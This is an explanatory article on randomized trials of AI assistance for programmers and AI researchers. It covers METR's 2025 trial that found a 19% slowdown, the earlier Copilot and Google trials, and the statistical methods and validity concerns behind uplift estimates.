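# Randomized trials of AI assistance on expert software and research productivity

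## What a productivity trial measures

A productivity trial of an AI system compares how long people's work takes, or how much they get done, with and without the system. In a randomized controlled trial, researchers randomly choose which people or tasks get the AI, so that they can attribute later differences to it. Since 2022, researchers have run such trials on programmers and, more recently, on people doing AI research. Uplift is the usual word for the improvement in human performance that access to an AI system causes, so Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) call these experiments "human uplift studies" in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*. They acknowledge that the name is a misnomer, since some of the studies find no improvement.

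Several of the trials come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. METR is funded mainly by donations and accepts no funding from AI companies, although it uses large amounts of free access to their models. It is interested in programmers partly because they build AI systems, so a tool that speeds them up may also contribute to AI research acceleration, an increase in the overall pace of AI progress due to AI itself.

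### Why chance has to choose

The easiest way to study an AI tool is to compare people who use it with people who don't. *Evolving with AI* (2026), a study of developers' activity logs, reports that the number of characters AI users typed grew by an average of 587 a month, against 75 for non-users. But the logs could show a similar difference even if the tool had no effect, because developers were not randomly assigned to use AI. For example, a developer who has just started on a large new project will type more each month and may also be readier to try a new tool.

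This error can be large. Suppose a firm has 100 fast programmers, who finish a job in four hours, and 100 slow ones, who need eight. The AI tool has no effect on anyone. Eighty of the fast programmers adopt it because they like new tools, but only 20 of the slow ones do. The users then average 4.8 hours and the non-users 7.2, so the tool appears to cut working time by a third. If the slow programmers had been the keen ones instead, the tool would have appeared to increase it.

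If a coin toss assigns the programmers instead, each group gets roughly 50 fast and 50 slow ones, both groups average about six hours, and the false effect disappears. Random assignment also evens out factors no one measured, such as motivation or the difficulty of the week's work, so even careful statistical adjustment of the logs is a weaker substitute. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026), which pools studies of AI in programming, grades each study for risk of bias. Its checklist for non-randomized studies starts with confounding (a hidden third factor, like speed in the example) and the selection of participants, while its checklist for randomized studies starts with whether the randomization was sound.

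Random assignment balances groups only on average, so in a small trial one group can get harder tasks by chance. METR's 2025 trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), found that AI slowed experienced open-source developers. In the raw averages, tasks on which they could use AI took 34% longer. The developers had forecast how long every task would take, and by those forecasts the AI tasks were slightly harder. Adjusting for this difference reduced the slowdown to 19%. The adjustment is fair because the developers made their forecasts before anyone knew which tasks would get AI.

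### People, tasks and outcomes

A trial can randomize people or tasks. If it randomizes people, each participant works either with AI or without it for the whole trial. Becker and colleagues randomized tasks instead. Developers listed jobs that needed doing in their own projects, and a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each one. This design gives a more precise estimate because programmers differ widely in speed, and those differences largely cancel when the same person works under both conditions. Splitting the sixteen developers into two groups of eight would have revealed very little, but together they supplied 246 tasks.

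When a trial randomizes individual tasks, participants can bias the result, even without meaning to, by choosing which tasks to submit. Someone who dreads doing a particular job without AI may leave it off the list, and the trial then loses the tasks on which AI would have helped most. This is a selection effect, a bias that arises when the people or tasks in a study differ from those left out. In a February review of its own methods, METR (2026) considered randomizing developers instead of tasks. It expected this to reduce the selection of tasks but worsen the selection of developers, and to make real effects harder to detect. Both designs are therefore open to selection effects once people have grown attached to their tools.

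Trials also differ in who picks the tasks. In a fixed-task trial, researchers give everyone the same task, which makes results easy to compare and leaves participants no say in what enters the study. But the task may not resemble anyone's job. In an early trial, Sida Peng and colleagues had programmers write a very basic web server in JavaScript. Becker and colleagues object that this is unlike most software work and probably close to text in the AI models' training data, which would exaggerate the AI's benefit. Workers' own tasks are realistic by definition, but they vary enormously in length and difficulty, so a trial needs many of them or good forecasts of how hard each one is.

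Trials also differ in the outcome they measure. Some measure output by counting lines of code, commits (saved sets of changes) or pull requests (proposed changes that a colleague reviews). AI can raise all of these counts without any more work getting done, because it may write wordier code that does the same thing, and a developer may split one large change into three small ones. Timing avoids this problem if the researchers fix the task before randomization, because they then measure how long a given piece of work takes, regardless of how many lines of code it produces. The field has not settled on a measure. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) reviewed the literature on AI coding assistants and found 187 different markers of productivity, of which a typical study used about five.

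Completion time doesn't measure whether a task was worth doing, and people with AI often switch to work that AI is good at. Value uplift is a broader measure of how much more valuable a person's total work becomes with AI, after accounting for these switches. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), participants' median estimate was 3x for the change in their speed but only 1.4x to 2x for the change in the value of their work, depending on the question. These are people's own guesses, so the sizes deserve little trust, but one would expect value to rise less than speed.

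### Permission and its comparison

METR's trials have two conditions, AI-allowed and AI-disallowed. A developer with an AI-allowed task may use AI but doesn't have to. Becker and colleagues watched and labelled a sample of screen recordings, and in 16.4% of those from AI-allowed tasks, the developer never prompted an AI model. The trial therefore measures the effect of being allowed to use AI, which medical statisticians would call an intention-to-treat effect.

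Permission to use AI usually has a weaker effect than use itself. Suppose AI halves the time on every task where people use it, and they use it on four out of five tasks of equal length. Permission then cuts total time by 40%, compared with 50% on the tasks where they use AI. Researchers can't correct for this by dropping the tasks on which people didn't use AI, because people choose those tasks themselves and the comparison would no longer be randomized. The effect of permission is often more useful to know anyway, because a company that releases a model decides who may use it but not whether they do. Permission could never slow down someone who cared only about speed and always knew when AI would help, so a slowdown means that people misjudged the tool or wanted something other than speed from it.

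The control condition, against which uplift is measured, seldom excludes AI entirely. Becker and colleagues allowed search engines on AI-disallowed tasks, though some of these run AI in the background, and they found developers using forbidden AI tools in three of 54 labelled recordings. An expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed noted that programmers had autocomplete long before they had Copilot, an AI assistant that suggests code. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from November, both groups had AI. Participants were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, both from Anthropic, and had eight hours of active work to make the same script run faster. Those with the newer model reached the older one's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours. This 1.8x speed-up is relative to another capable model, and the speed-up over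 no AI could be quite different.

### Converting time into speed

Becker and colleagues define their main quantity, the change in completion time, as a ratio of averages:

change in completion time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

A positive value means slower work and a negative value faster work. Other researchers prefer a speed multiplier, which is the time without AI divided by the time with it. One converts into the other:

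speed multiplier = 1 ÷ (1 + change in completion time)

For a change of +19%, this gives 1 ÷ 1.19, or 0.84x. The three figures below come up often. In the last row, the older model replaces "no AI".

| Result | Change in completion time | A ten-hour job now takes | Speed multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 2025 trial | +19% | 11.9 hours | 0.84x |
| Its repeat, developers who came back | −18% | 8.2 hours | 1.22x |
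| METR's fixed-task pilot, newer model against older | −44% | 5.6 hours | 1.8x |

Reductions in time and gains in speed are easy to confuse. An 18% cut in time is a 22% gain in speed, and Becker and colleagues concede that their use of "speedup" for a change in time is a mild abuse of language. The difference between the two scales also widens as effects grow. Going from 90% less time to 95% less doubles the speed, from 10x to 20x.

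Each figure is an estimate from a limited number of tasks, and its confidence interval indicates how much chance could have shifted it. METR gives a 95% interval of +2% to +39% for the 19% slowdown. If researchers reran the trial many times and built an interval the same way each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect.

Becker and colleagues estimated the effect on the logarithm of time, so that a doubling counts equally on a short task and a long one. They went 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate (a standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) and converted both ends back into percentages, which is why 19% is not exactly midway between them. Calculated back from the published numbers, the estimate was about 0.174 and its standard error about 0.079. The lower end is then 0.174 − 0.155 = 0.019, or +2%, and the upper end is 0.329,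 or +39%.

Expressed as multipliers, the interval runs from 0.72x to 0.98x, so even its most favourable end is a slight slowdown. For the −18% in the repeat trial, the interval runs from −38% to +9%, or from 1.61x to 0.92x. This includes 1x, so the result is compatible with no effect as well as with a large gain.

These intervals account only for chance. If developers kept the tasks best suited to AI out of a trial, the whole interval would be in the wrong place, and its width would not show the error. Researchers must also judge which sources of chance to include. When Becker and colleagues accounted for chance in which developers took part, as well as in the tasks, the interval was somewhat wider.

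### Three kinds of validity

Researchers classify the problems in such a study, other than chance error, by the kind of validity they damage, and Paskov and colleagues use three kinds. Construct validity is the extent to which a study's treatment, measures, settings and participants correspond to the ideas they are meant to represent. The number of characters typed, for example, is a doubtful measure of productivity. Internal validity is the extent to which the assumptions needed to attribute a difference to the AI hold within the study. It suffers when people in the control group quietly use AI. External validity is the extent to which an effect found in the study holds for other people, settings and outcomes. An effect found on a toy web server, for example, may not hold for a codebase of a million lines.

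### Why research uplift bears on release

Paskov and colleagues note that decisions about deploying AI models increasingly draw on uplift studies. Uplift for researchers is a particular worry. Some economic models, according to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, predict that automating AI research could compress many years of progress into months, and AI developers have named this as a key capability to monitor. Even without full automation, a model that greatly speeds up the people who build AI could matter, because releasing it also spreads some of the ability to build stronger models, including to groups that would take fewer precautions. Companies already guard this kind of knowledge. Anthropic redacted from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the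 ground that it "could accelerate other AI developers". A trial captures only part of a model's effect on AI progress. If coding fills half of a researcher's week and AI doubles coding speed, the week's work still takes three-quarters of the time, a multiplier of 1.33x, and experiments may still have to wait for computing power.

The stakes are higher with an open-weight release, in which a developer publishes the model's parameters so that anyone can run and modify it. A company that hosts a model on its own servers can monitor its use, tighten the safeguards or withdraw it. Nobody can withdraw weights once they are public, which is why *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) emphasizes what a developer does before release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) would permit openness in tiers, and only where a developer can demonstrate that release is sufficiently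 safe. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) argues that two equally capable models can warrant different release policies if, for example, outsiders already have a good substitute for one of them. It treats as an open question whether the benefits of running models locally, such as privacy and lower cost, justify losing the ability to withdraw them. The choice of control condition therefore matters in a trial. A model may show large uplift over no AI but very little over the best model that anyone can already download, and the second comparison comes closer to measuring what a release would add.

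## The first coding trials, 2022–2024

Before 2025, most published trials of AI coding assistants found that programmers worked faster with them. These assistants were simpler than later coding agents, which edit files, run commands and correct their own work over many steps. GitHub Copilot, which most of these trials tested, suggested the next lines or a whole function as a programmer typed, and the programmer accepted or ignored each suggestion.

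### Freelancers and a web server

In May and June 2022, just before Copilot became generally available, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues ran what they believed to be the first controlled experiment on AI tools in professional software development (*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, 2023). Three of the four authors worked for GitHub, which makes Copilot, or its owner, Microsoft.

The researchers hired 95 programmers through Upwork, a freelancing platform, and randomly gave 45 of them Copilot. The other 50 worked without it but could search the web. Everyone had to write a toy web server in JavaScript. Pay ranged from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours. A system built for marking students' coding assignments recorded the time from when a participant opened the task to the first submission that passed all 12 automatic tests. Participants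 could read the tests as they worked.

Those who finished took 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 without it, a 55.8% cut in time or a speed multiplier of 2.26x. The 95% interval runs from 21% to 89%, or about 1.3x to 9x, so the trial is much better evidence that Copilot helped on this task than of how much it helped. The four slowest participants were all in the control group, but the result held when the researchers excluded them.

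Dropouts are a bigger worry. Only 35 of the 45 people in one group and 35 of the 50 in the other finished the task and the survey, and the averages cover only them. Randomization made the original groups comparable, but it can't guarantee that the finishers were. The true gain was larger than 55.8% if the slowest programmers gave up more often without Copilot, and smaller if they gave up more often with it.

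Participants who used Copilot estimated afterwards that it had raised their productivity by 35% on average, which was too low. The control group watched a one-minute video about Copilot and gave the same average estimate of how much it would have helped them. People apparently learned little from an hour of use about how much time the tool saved.

Other early evidence also suggested that AI assistance helps developers. *Sea Change in Software Development* (2023) describes Copilot's impact as "large and accelerating" because developers accepted a growing share of its suggestions over several months. But people may accept more suggestions only because they trust the tool more, and an accepted suggestion may still need rewriting. The paper calls for experiments in real workplaces. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, review several other early studies, including a six-week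 experiment at ANZ Bank in which about 100 participants solved Python exercises 42.3% faster with Copilot.

### Engineers at Google

In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) started from the toy web server task and designed one closer to normal work at Google, their employer. Participants received ten files containing 474 lines of C++ code. They had to add a service that recorded a fictional product's messages in Google's storage system, update the related files, and get all the tests to pass.

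The trial took place in June and July 2024 with 96 full-time engineers who had been at Google for at least a year. The researchers trained all of them on three AI features, then randomly assigned half to switch the features on and half to switch them off. One feature completed code as the engineer typed, another adapted pasted code to the surrounding code, and the third edited code in response to a written instruction.

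The 93 engineers who finished took 96 minutes on average with AI and 114 without it, a difference of 16%. The paper's headline figure of 21% comes from a regression on the logarithm of time, which a few very slow participants affect less. On that scale, a simple comparison of the two groups is statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.038. (If AI had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 4% of the time.)

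The result becomes weaker after adjustment for differences between the groups. By chance, 44% of the engineers in the AI group normally coded for at least five hours a day, compared with 28% of the control group, and engineers who coded that much were about 32% faster on the task with or without AI. The estimated time saving is 26% with an adjustment only for familiarity with the language and the type of task. When Paradis and colleagues adjusted instead for coding hours, seniority and previous use of AI, it fell to 21%, with a p-value of 0.086. Converted from logarithms, the 95% interval for the change in completion time runs from −40% to +3%. The best estimate is therefore a 21% saving, but the tools may have made no difference.

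Paradis and colleagues acknowledge that they were evaluating their own team's tools. They also warn against assuming that an effect found with Google's internal tools in the summer of 2024 will hold for other tools or later years.

### Rollouts at three companies

In both of these trials, people worked for an hour or two on an assigned task. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) used data from developers doing their ordinary jobs at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. According to the MIT Sloan School of Management, the companies designed and ran the trials, and the researchers analysed the data. Nobody registered an analysis plan in advance.

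The three companies introduced Copilot in different ways:

- Microsoft began in September 2022 with 1,746 developers, mostly in the United States. It randomly chose about half of them, some individually and some by team, and emailed them an invitation to use Copilot.
- Accenture began in July 2023 with 320 developers in Southeast Asia and gave 61% of them access. It also offered training and asked managers to encourage use.
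- The manufacturer invited all 3,054 of its developers within about six weeks in the autumn of 2023, but randomized the order in which teams got access.

The main outcome was the number of pull requests a developer completed each week, which is a very noisy measure. Developers at Microsoft averaged 0.86 a week before the trial, and in most weeks a developer completed none.

Many developers also ignored the invitation. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of the invited group signed up in the first two weeks, and it took two reminders in February 2023 to raise that to 42.5%. By April so many people in the control group were asking for Copilot that Microsoft ended the trial early. The invitation therefore had only a small effect. Over the first 29 weeks, invited developers completed 3.9% more pull requests than the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

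To estimate the effect of using Copilot, Cui and colleagues in essence divided the effect of the invitation by the share of developers whom it led to adopt the tool:

effect of adoption = effect of the invitation ÷ difference in adoption between the groups

The difference in adoption averaged about 18 percentage points over those 29 weeks, and dividing 3.9% by 0.18 gives an estimated effect of about 22%. This method assumes that an invitation had no effect on people who never used Copilot. The division also magnifies the noise, so for their preferred estimates the researchers gave more weight to the weeks in which adoption differed most between the groups. The 95% intervals below are based on their published standard errors.

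| Company | Developers analysed | Increase in weekly pull requests | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,521 | 27% | +2% to +53% |
| Accenture | 316 | 18% | −19% to +55% |
| Electronics manufacturer | 3,030 | 54% | −30% to +138% |
| All three | 4,867 | 26% | +6% to +46% |

The evidence is weaker than the total of 4,867 developers suggests. The combined figure weights each company by the precision of its estimate. The manufacturer employed most of the developers, but its estimate is so imprecise that it gets only about 6% of the weight, while Microsoft gets about 64%. The result also depends on how the researchers weighted the weeks. If all weeks count equally, the combined increase drops to 19%, with an interval from −11% to +48%.

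Accenture had also started an earlier trial but abandoned it after laying off 42% of the participants. Among those who stayed, the estimated effect was a 39% fall in pull requests, with a standard error almost as large. Including this trial lowers the combined increase from 26% to 21%. The journal version of *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* still reports 26% in its abstract but adds that results vary across experiments.

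The evidence on quality was mixed. At Microsoft, the share of reviewers who approved a given pull request rose by about 10%. At Accenture, developers with Copilot compiled their code (turned it into a program that can run) almost twice as often, but the success rate of these attempts fell by 17%. The developers may have been accepting suggestions and compiling to test them.

### Maintaining the code afterwards

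In late 2024, Borg and colleagues tested whether code written with AI is harder for other developers to change. Of the 151 participants, 95% were professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a small Java web application for finding recipes, producing 39 versions with AI and 37 without. In the second phase, 75 other developers each received one of these versions at random and extended it without AI.

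In the first phase, the median completion time was 30.7% shorter with AI. This is consistent with the earlier trials, but the researchers did not randomize who used AI. They put people who already liked working with it in the AI group so that participants would be less likely to break the rules. They therefore make no causal claim about the time saving.

The second phase, a randomized trial, found no significant difference. Developers took a median of 136 minutes to extend code written with AI and 173 minutes to extend code written without it. The interval for the difference runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower for the code written with AI. An automatic maintainability score, from 1 to 10, averaged 8.49 for the final versions that began as code written with AI and 8.44 for the others. Automatic tests covered about 70% of the code in both groups.

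These results make a large loss of maintainability unlikely, at least for one small change to a small program. The trial could have missed a moderate loss, because Borg and colleagues had wanted 128 people in the second phase and had 75, which gave them only a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. About half of all participants took breaks, so many of the completion times are their own estimates.

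### Set tasks and output counts

Li, Ye and Olowoniyi (2026), in *Engineering Signals of Human–AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era*, still summarize the controlled experiments as showing gains of 26% to 56%. That range mixes a 26% increase in output with a 56% cut in time. Converted to speed multipliers, the web server trial's result is 2.26x and the Google trial's 21% cut in time is 1.27x. The result from the three companies is 1.26x, if developers' hours and the size of a pull request stayed the same. The two estimates from large companies are therefore nearly equal, and the freelancers' gain in the web server trial is far larger. Both large-company estimates are imprecise enough that their closeness could be chance.

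Becker and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers cannot tell from set tasks or output counts how much faster real work gets done. The web server task probably resembled code in Copilot's training data, which included a large amount of public GitHub code.

Set tasks also require no knowledge of a particular codebase. Even the Google engineers were editing files they had never seen. Someone who has maintained a project for years knows why an odd piece of code is there and what will break if it changes, and an AI model usually lacks this knowledge. A task that is new to everyone removes the maintainer's advantage, so it probably overstates how useful the AI would be to them.

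Output counts can rise without any more work getting done, and lines of code are the clearest example. In the first phase of Borg and colleagues' experiment, one participant pushed the AI to its limits and added 10,788 lines, compared with a median of 123 for the AI group. The extra lines added no features beyond the one requested, and about 90% of the total was comments, tests and a large styling library.

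Pull requests are a better unit because a colleague normally has to review each one. Cui and colleagues argue that the size of a pull request probably stays fairly stable within a company, since local habits determine it. But a new tool can change those habits. At Microsoft, pull requests rose by 27% and commits by 18%, as one would expect if developers were submitting smaller pieces of work, but both estimates are too noisy to show whether they were.

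The strength of the field trials is that they cover ordinary work on a large scale, with tasks that nobody picked to suit an AI. Cui and colleagues observed almost five thousand developers in their regular jobs, some of them over several years, and consider this strong support for external validity. They also find it unsurprising that the gain was smaller than in the web server trial, because Copilot helps less with some kinds of code and coding is only part of a developer's job.

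This is a good answer to the objection about artificial tasks, but not to the objection about counting. A larger sample makes the count of pull requests more precise without showing how much work each one contains. The company-wide output data that appeared in 2026 have the same problem. In its 2025 trial, METR responded to this problem by timing real tasks that developers had defined before random assignment.

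Later reviews haven't replaced the early estimates with a single number. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* combines 16 estimates and finds an average gain of 0.33 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.58, but the estimates vary far more than chance would explain. Given the spread it reports, the true effect in a new setting could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.6 to +1.2 standard deviations, so AI could slow some people down even though the average effect is positive. Wittig and Mailach likewise conclude that AI assistants can support productivity but that the evidence doesn't justify conclusions that ignore context.

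### Junior and senior developers

Less experienced developers seemed to benefit more from AI assistance. In the web server trial, each additional year of professional coding reduced the time saved by about eight minutes, though the p-value was 0.063, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Participants had six years of experience on average. Borg and colleagues report a similar pattern at ANZ Bank, where the people least proficient in Python gained most.

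The largest body of evidence came from Microsoft, the only one of the three companies for which Cui and colleagues knew developers' seniority. Junior developers who adopted Copilot completed 40% more pull requests, and senior developers 7% more. Developers who had joined Microsoft recently completed 39% more, compared with 13% for those who had been there longer. Neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.13 and 0.21). Newer staff were also more likely to try Copilot and to keep using it.

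The effect of the invitation alone differed more clearly between junior and senior developers. It raised junior developers' output by 13% and lowered senior developers' by 8%, a statistically significant difference. Seniors' lower take-up can't fully explain this, because an invitation that people ignore should have no effect. The fall among senior developers may be chance, or Copilot may have hindered them.

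*Case Studies of How Generative Artificial Intelligence is Changing Work*, a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, combined these results with a study of customer service agents. It reported that AI tools had helped less experienced workers more, and stressed that much remained unknown about who would be affected most.

In the Google trial, by contrast, senior engineers appeared to gain slightly more from AI than junior ones, but with a p-value of 0.71 this is hardly evidence. Paradis and colleagues suggest it might be true because AI could not yet make up for a lack of skill on a task as complex as theirs. The opposite result would be just as easy to explain, since an assistant that supplies standard code saves little time for someone who could have written it quickly.

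By the end of 2024, no trial had directly tested either explanation. The freelancers and the Google engineers had worked on unfamiliar code. Microsoft's senior developers had worked on their own products, but the company had counted their pull requests without timing their tasks, and its "longer-serving" group included people with only a few years at the firm. The early trials therefore did not show how AI affected the speed of experts on projects they knew well.

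## The 2025 trial that found a slowdown

METR's 2025 trial timed experts on real work in projects they knew well. Between February and June, 16 developers completed 246 tasks from their own open-source projects. After adjustment for difficulty, tasks on which AI was allowed took 19% longer than the others. The developers had expected AI to save them time, and afterward they still believed that it had.

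### The developers and their projects

METR looked for participants through its professional networks, on Reddit forums and among active contributors to popular GitHub projects. Fifty-one developers filled in a first survey. METR narrowed them down to about 20 who had a substantial record on their project and were able to take part, but several of those dropped out early. Becker and colleagues excluded the work of three developers, two because their projects paused indefinitely and one for cheating widely in a first set of tasks.

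The 16 who remained typically had more than ten years' experience as software engineers. On average, they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it. *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality* (Becker, 2025) puts their average rank among their project's contributors at about third. The projects included scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and GHC, a compiler for the programming language Haskell. The average project was about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code, whereas participants in the Google trial started from 474 lines. The projects had high standards, and another contributor typically reviewed each change.

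METR paid the developers $150 an hour. It decided against a bonus for each finished task, which might have tempted people to split tasks up or lower their standards. Becker acknowledges that hourly pay gives people little reason to hurry, but he saw no convincing sign in the screen recordings that anyone was working slowly to earn more. The tasks took about 490 hours in total, which comes to roughly $74,000.

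### What each condition allowed

On AI-allowed tasks, developers could use any AI tool or none. METR gave them subscriptions to Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in chat window, AI autocomplete and a coding agent. These tools could do much more than the version of Copilot in the first trials. Before the trial, 93% of the developers had used AI chat tools such as ChatGPT, but only 44% had used Cursor. In a half-hour call, METR checked that each developer could get the agent to change a file in their own project, accept the change and undo it.

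The developers mostly used models from Anthropic. Of the labelled recordings of AI-allowed tasks, 34% showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its ordinary mode, 25% showed it in its slower "thinking" mode, and 23% showed Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These were among the best models available in February and March 2025, when the developers did most of the work.

In the AI-disallowed condition, developers could not use any generative AI, including chatbots, coding agents and autocomplete based on a language model, such as Copilot. They could still use the older kind of autocomplete, which matches what a programmer types against names already in the code. They worked much as they would have before Copilot existed, apart from any AI built into their search engines.

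### One task from start to finish

One of the tasks came from stdlib, a large JavaScript library. Its function for splitting text into sentences mishandled repeated punctuation. Given "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!", it returned three sentences, two of which were single exclamation marks.

The developer described the bug and forecast that the fix would take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. METR's simulated coin flip then assigned the task to the AI-disallowed condition. Under the usual procedure, the developer recorded the screen while working and submitted the result as a pull request. Another contributor then reviewed it, and the developer made any requested changes. The developer reported 24 minutes of work before the review and none after it, so the time recorded for the trial was 24 minutes, less than half the one-hour forecast. Nobody can know how long the same fix would have taken with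 AI, because a developer can do a task only once.

Developers counted only the time they spent actively working, not the time they spent waiting for a reviewer. About 12% of the tasks had not gone through review when the study ended. For these, Becker and colleagues filled in the average post-review time for the task's condition, which was 15 minutes for AI-allowed tasks and 9 minutes for the others.

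The main measurements are thus times reported by the developers themselves. Becker and colleagues checked these times against the lengths of the screen recordings. On tasks with both measures, the slowdown was 24% using reported times and 25% using recordings, so misreporting is unlikely to have caused it.

One participant, the only active maintainer of jsdom, published a detailed account on domenic.me. The project recreates most of a web browser in JavaScript, and the developer worked on 19 tasks over several weekends. The work was mostly normal, but being recorded made it harder to drift to other things, because someone might watch the recordings. Recording applied to both conditions, so it should have affected the comparison less than the absolute times.

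### Why METR fixed the tasks first

METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI only after the developer had described it and forecast how long it would take. If developers had known the condition first, they might have listed a batch of repetitive tests when AI was allowed and a delicate repair they already knew how to make when it wasn't. A difference in time could then have come from the kind of work rather than from AI. Newman (2025), in *Not So Fast*, names this as a weakness of the company trials of Copilot, in which developers defined their tasks after learning whether they would have AI.

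Defining the tasks in advance also settles what counts as one piece of work. The jsdom maintainer had to find out why the project's tests sometimes ran very slowly, and was allowed to use AI. The job produced five pull requests, so counting those would have made it look highly productive. METR counted it as a single task, which took 4 hours and 7 minutes when the maintainer had forecast 30 minutes.

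A task description still leaves developers some freedom in how much work they do. Two people can fix the same bug but write very different numbers of tests, and the same person can be more thorough when an AI writes the code. METR's design reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

### The regression

Becker and colleagues estimated the change in completion time with a regression that also uses each developer's forecast:

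log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε

Here T is the time a task took, and AI equals 1 if the task was AI-allowed and 0 if it was not. F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, which serves as a measure of difficulty, and ε covers everything else that made the task quicker or slower. The regression finds the values of α, β and δ that fit the 246 tasks best. This formula converts β from logarithms back into a percentage:

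change in completion time = e^β − 1

An estimate of about 0.174 for β gives e^0.174 − 1, or 19%.

If δ were exactly 1, the calculation would amount to dividing each task's actual time by its forecast and comparing these ratios between the conditions, which is roughly how Newman explains it. The ratio is 0.4 for the punctuation bug, about 8 for the slow tests in jsdom, and 0.3 for one of the maintainer's AI-disallowed bug fixes, which took 6 minutes instead of 20. Developers tend to be too optimistic about how long work will take, but the developers in this trial made their forecasts before the coin flip, so their optimism should affect both conditions equally.

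We can learn almost nothing from a single task when the ratios vary this much. The jsdom maintainer wondered whether the random assignment had been unlucky, since two of the AI-allowed tasks had each overrun by more than three hours. But both conditions had large errors in both directions, so the maintainer decided bad luck was not the explanation and trusted the average over all the tasks.

### From 34% to 19%

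The raw gap of 34% overstates the slowdown because the AI-allowed tasks happened to be somewhat harder. Developers had forecast that these tasks would take 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the AI-disallowed tasks. Chance often produces a difference this large between the forecasts (p = 0.28), but it still distorts the comparison. Dividing 1.34 by the ratio of the forecasts, 116 ÷ 106, roughly corrects for this and leaves a slowdown of about 22%.

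The remaining difference comes from the kind of average. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) reanalyzed METR's public data and found that, after adjusting for difficulty, the slowdown is 24% when comparing average times and 19% in a regression on logarithms, which gives long tasks less weight. Lijo prefers comparing average times because managers want to know the effect on total hours, while 19% better describes a typical task. Becker and colleagues attribute the drop from 34% to 19% to difficulty alone, but by Lijo's figures difficulty accounts for about ten of the fifteen points.

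The 95% interval, from +2% to +39%, contains both estimates and would also contain zero if it were slightly wider. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that AI slowed these developers down, weak evidence about how much, and strong evidence against the large time savings that most people expected.

The slowdown was widespread, not the result of a few very slow tasks. When Becker and colleagues sorted the tasks in each condition from quickest to slowest, the AI-allowed tasks took longer at almost every point in the ranking. They also estimated the effect for each developer separately and found that 75% were slower with AI. These individual estimates are very rough, since one developer contributed only two tasks.

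Newman calls the result a 19% fall in productivity, but a speed multiplier of 0.84x means about 16% less work per hour.

### What people expected

Each developer forecast how long every task would take with and without AI. They expected a typical task to take about 112 minutes without AI and 85 with it, a saving of 24% (figures calculated from the published averages). In a survey at the end of the study, they estimated how much AI had changed the time their tasks took. Their average estimate, weighted by the number of tasks each had completed, was a saving of 20%.

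Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result. The experts received a description of the trial, a list of the projects and figures on how familiar the developers were with AI tools. They had a financial incentive to be accurate; most could earn up to $50, and the payment fell with the square of their error. Someone who predicted a speed multiplier of 1.6x would have received about $21 if the true multiplier was 0.84x.

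| Source | Change in completion time | Speed multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 1.64x |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 1.61x |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% | 1.32x |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% | 1.25x |
| Measured result | +19% | 0.84x |

The developers' estimate after the study was wrong by 39 percentage points, which METR later rounded to 40 when it warned readers not to take survey answers about productivity at face value. The participants were better placed than most people to judge their own speed, because they had to record their time on every task. But they never saw the same task done both with and without AI, so they could compare their time only with a guess about how long the task would otherwise have taken.

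The jsdom maintainer describes how work can feel faster without being faster. The maintainer made repetitive jobs into a kind of game, trying to get the agent to do everything with as little help as possible, and found this more enjoyable than writing similar code over and over. The maintainer saw how much time the agent's mistakes had taken only when rereading the notes from each task.

People sometimes underestimate the benefit. In the web server trial, the freelancers with Copilot guessed that it had raised their productivity by 35%, well below the measured gain. The error varies between settings in both size and direction, so researchers can't correct survey answers by subtracting a fixed amount.

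### What the developers could predict

The developers judged the relative length of their tasks fairly well. The correlation between forecast and actual time was 0.64 for AI-allowed tasks, using the forecast with AI, and 0.59 for AI-disallowed tasks, using the forecast without AI. The forecasts are therefore useful in the regression, because they explain a good part of the variation in how long tasks took.

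The developers even had some sense of where AI would help most. Becker and colleagues divided the tasks into three groups by how much time the developers expected AI to save. AI did not slow them down in the group where they expected to save at least a third of their time. The slowdown was larger in the middle group and largest in the group where they expected to save the least. The groups are small, so this pattern is only suggestive, but it fits with the correlations. The developers were still wrong about the overall benefit, and someone who expects AI to save time on almost every task has no reason to work without it, even when the rules permit it.

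### Where the time went

Reviewers watched 128 of the screen recordings, which total 143 hours and cover 29% of the time developers spent on the tasks. They labelled what the developer was doing, timed to within about ten seconds, using 27 categories such as reading code, running tests and waiting for an AI to respond. METR planned to check one submission in ten and offered a $250 bonus for accurate timing.

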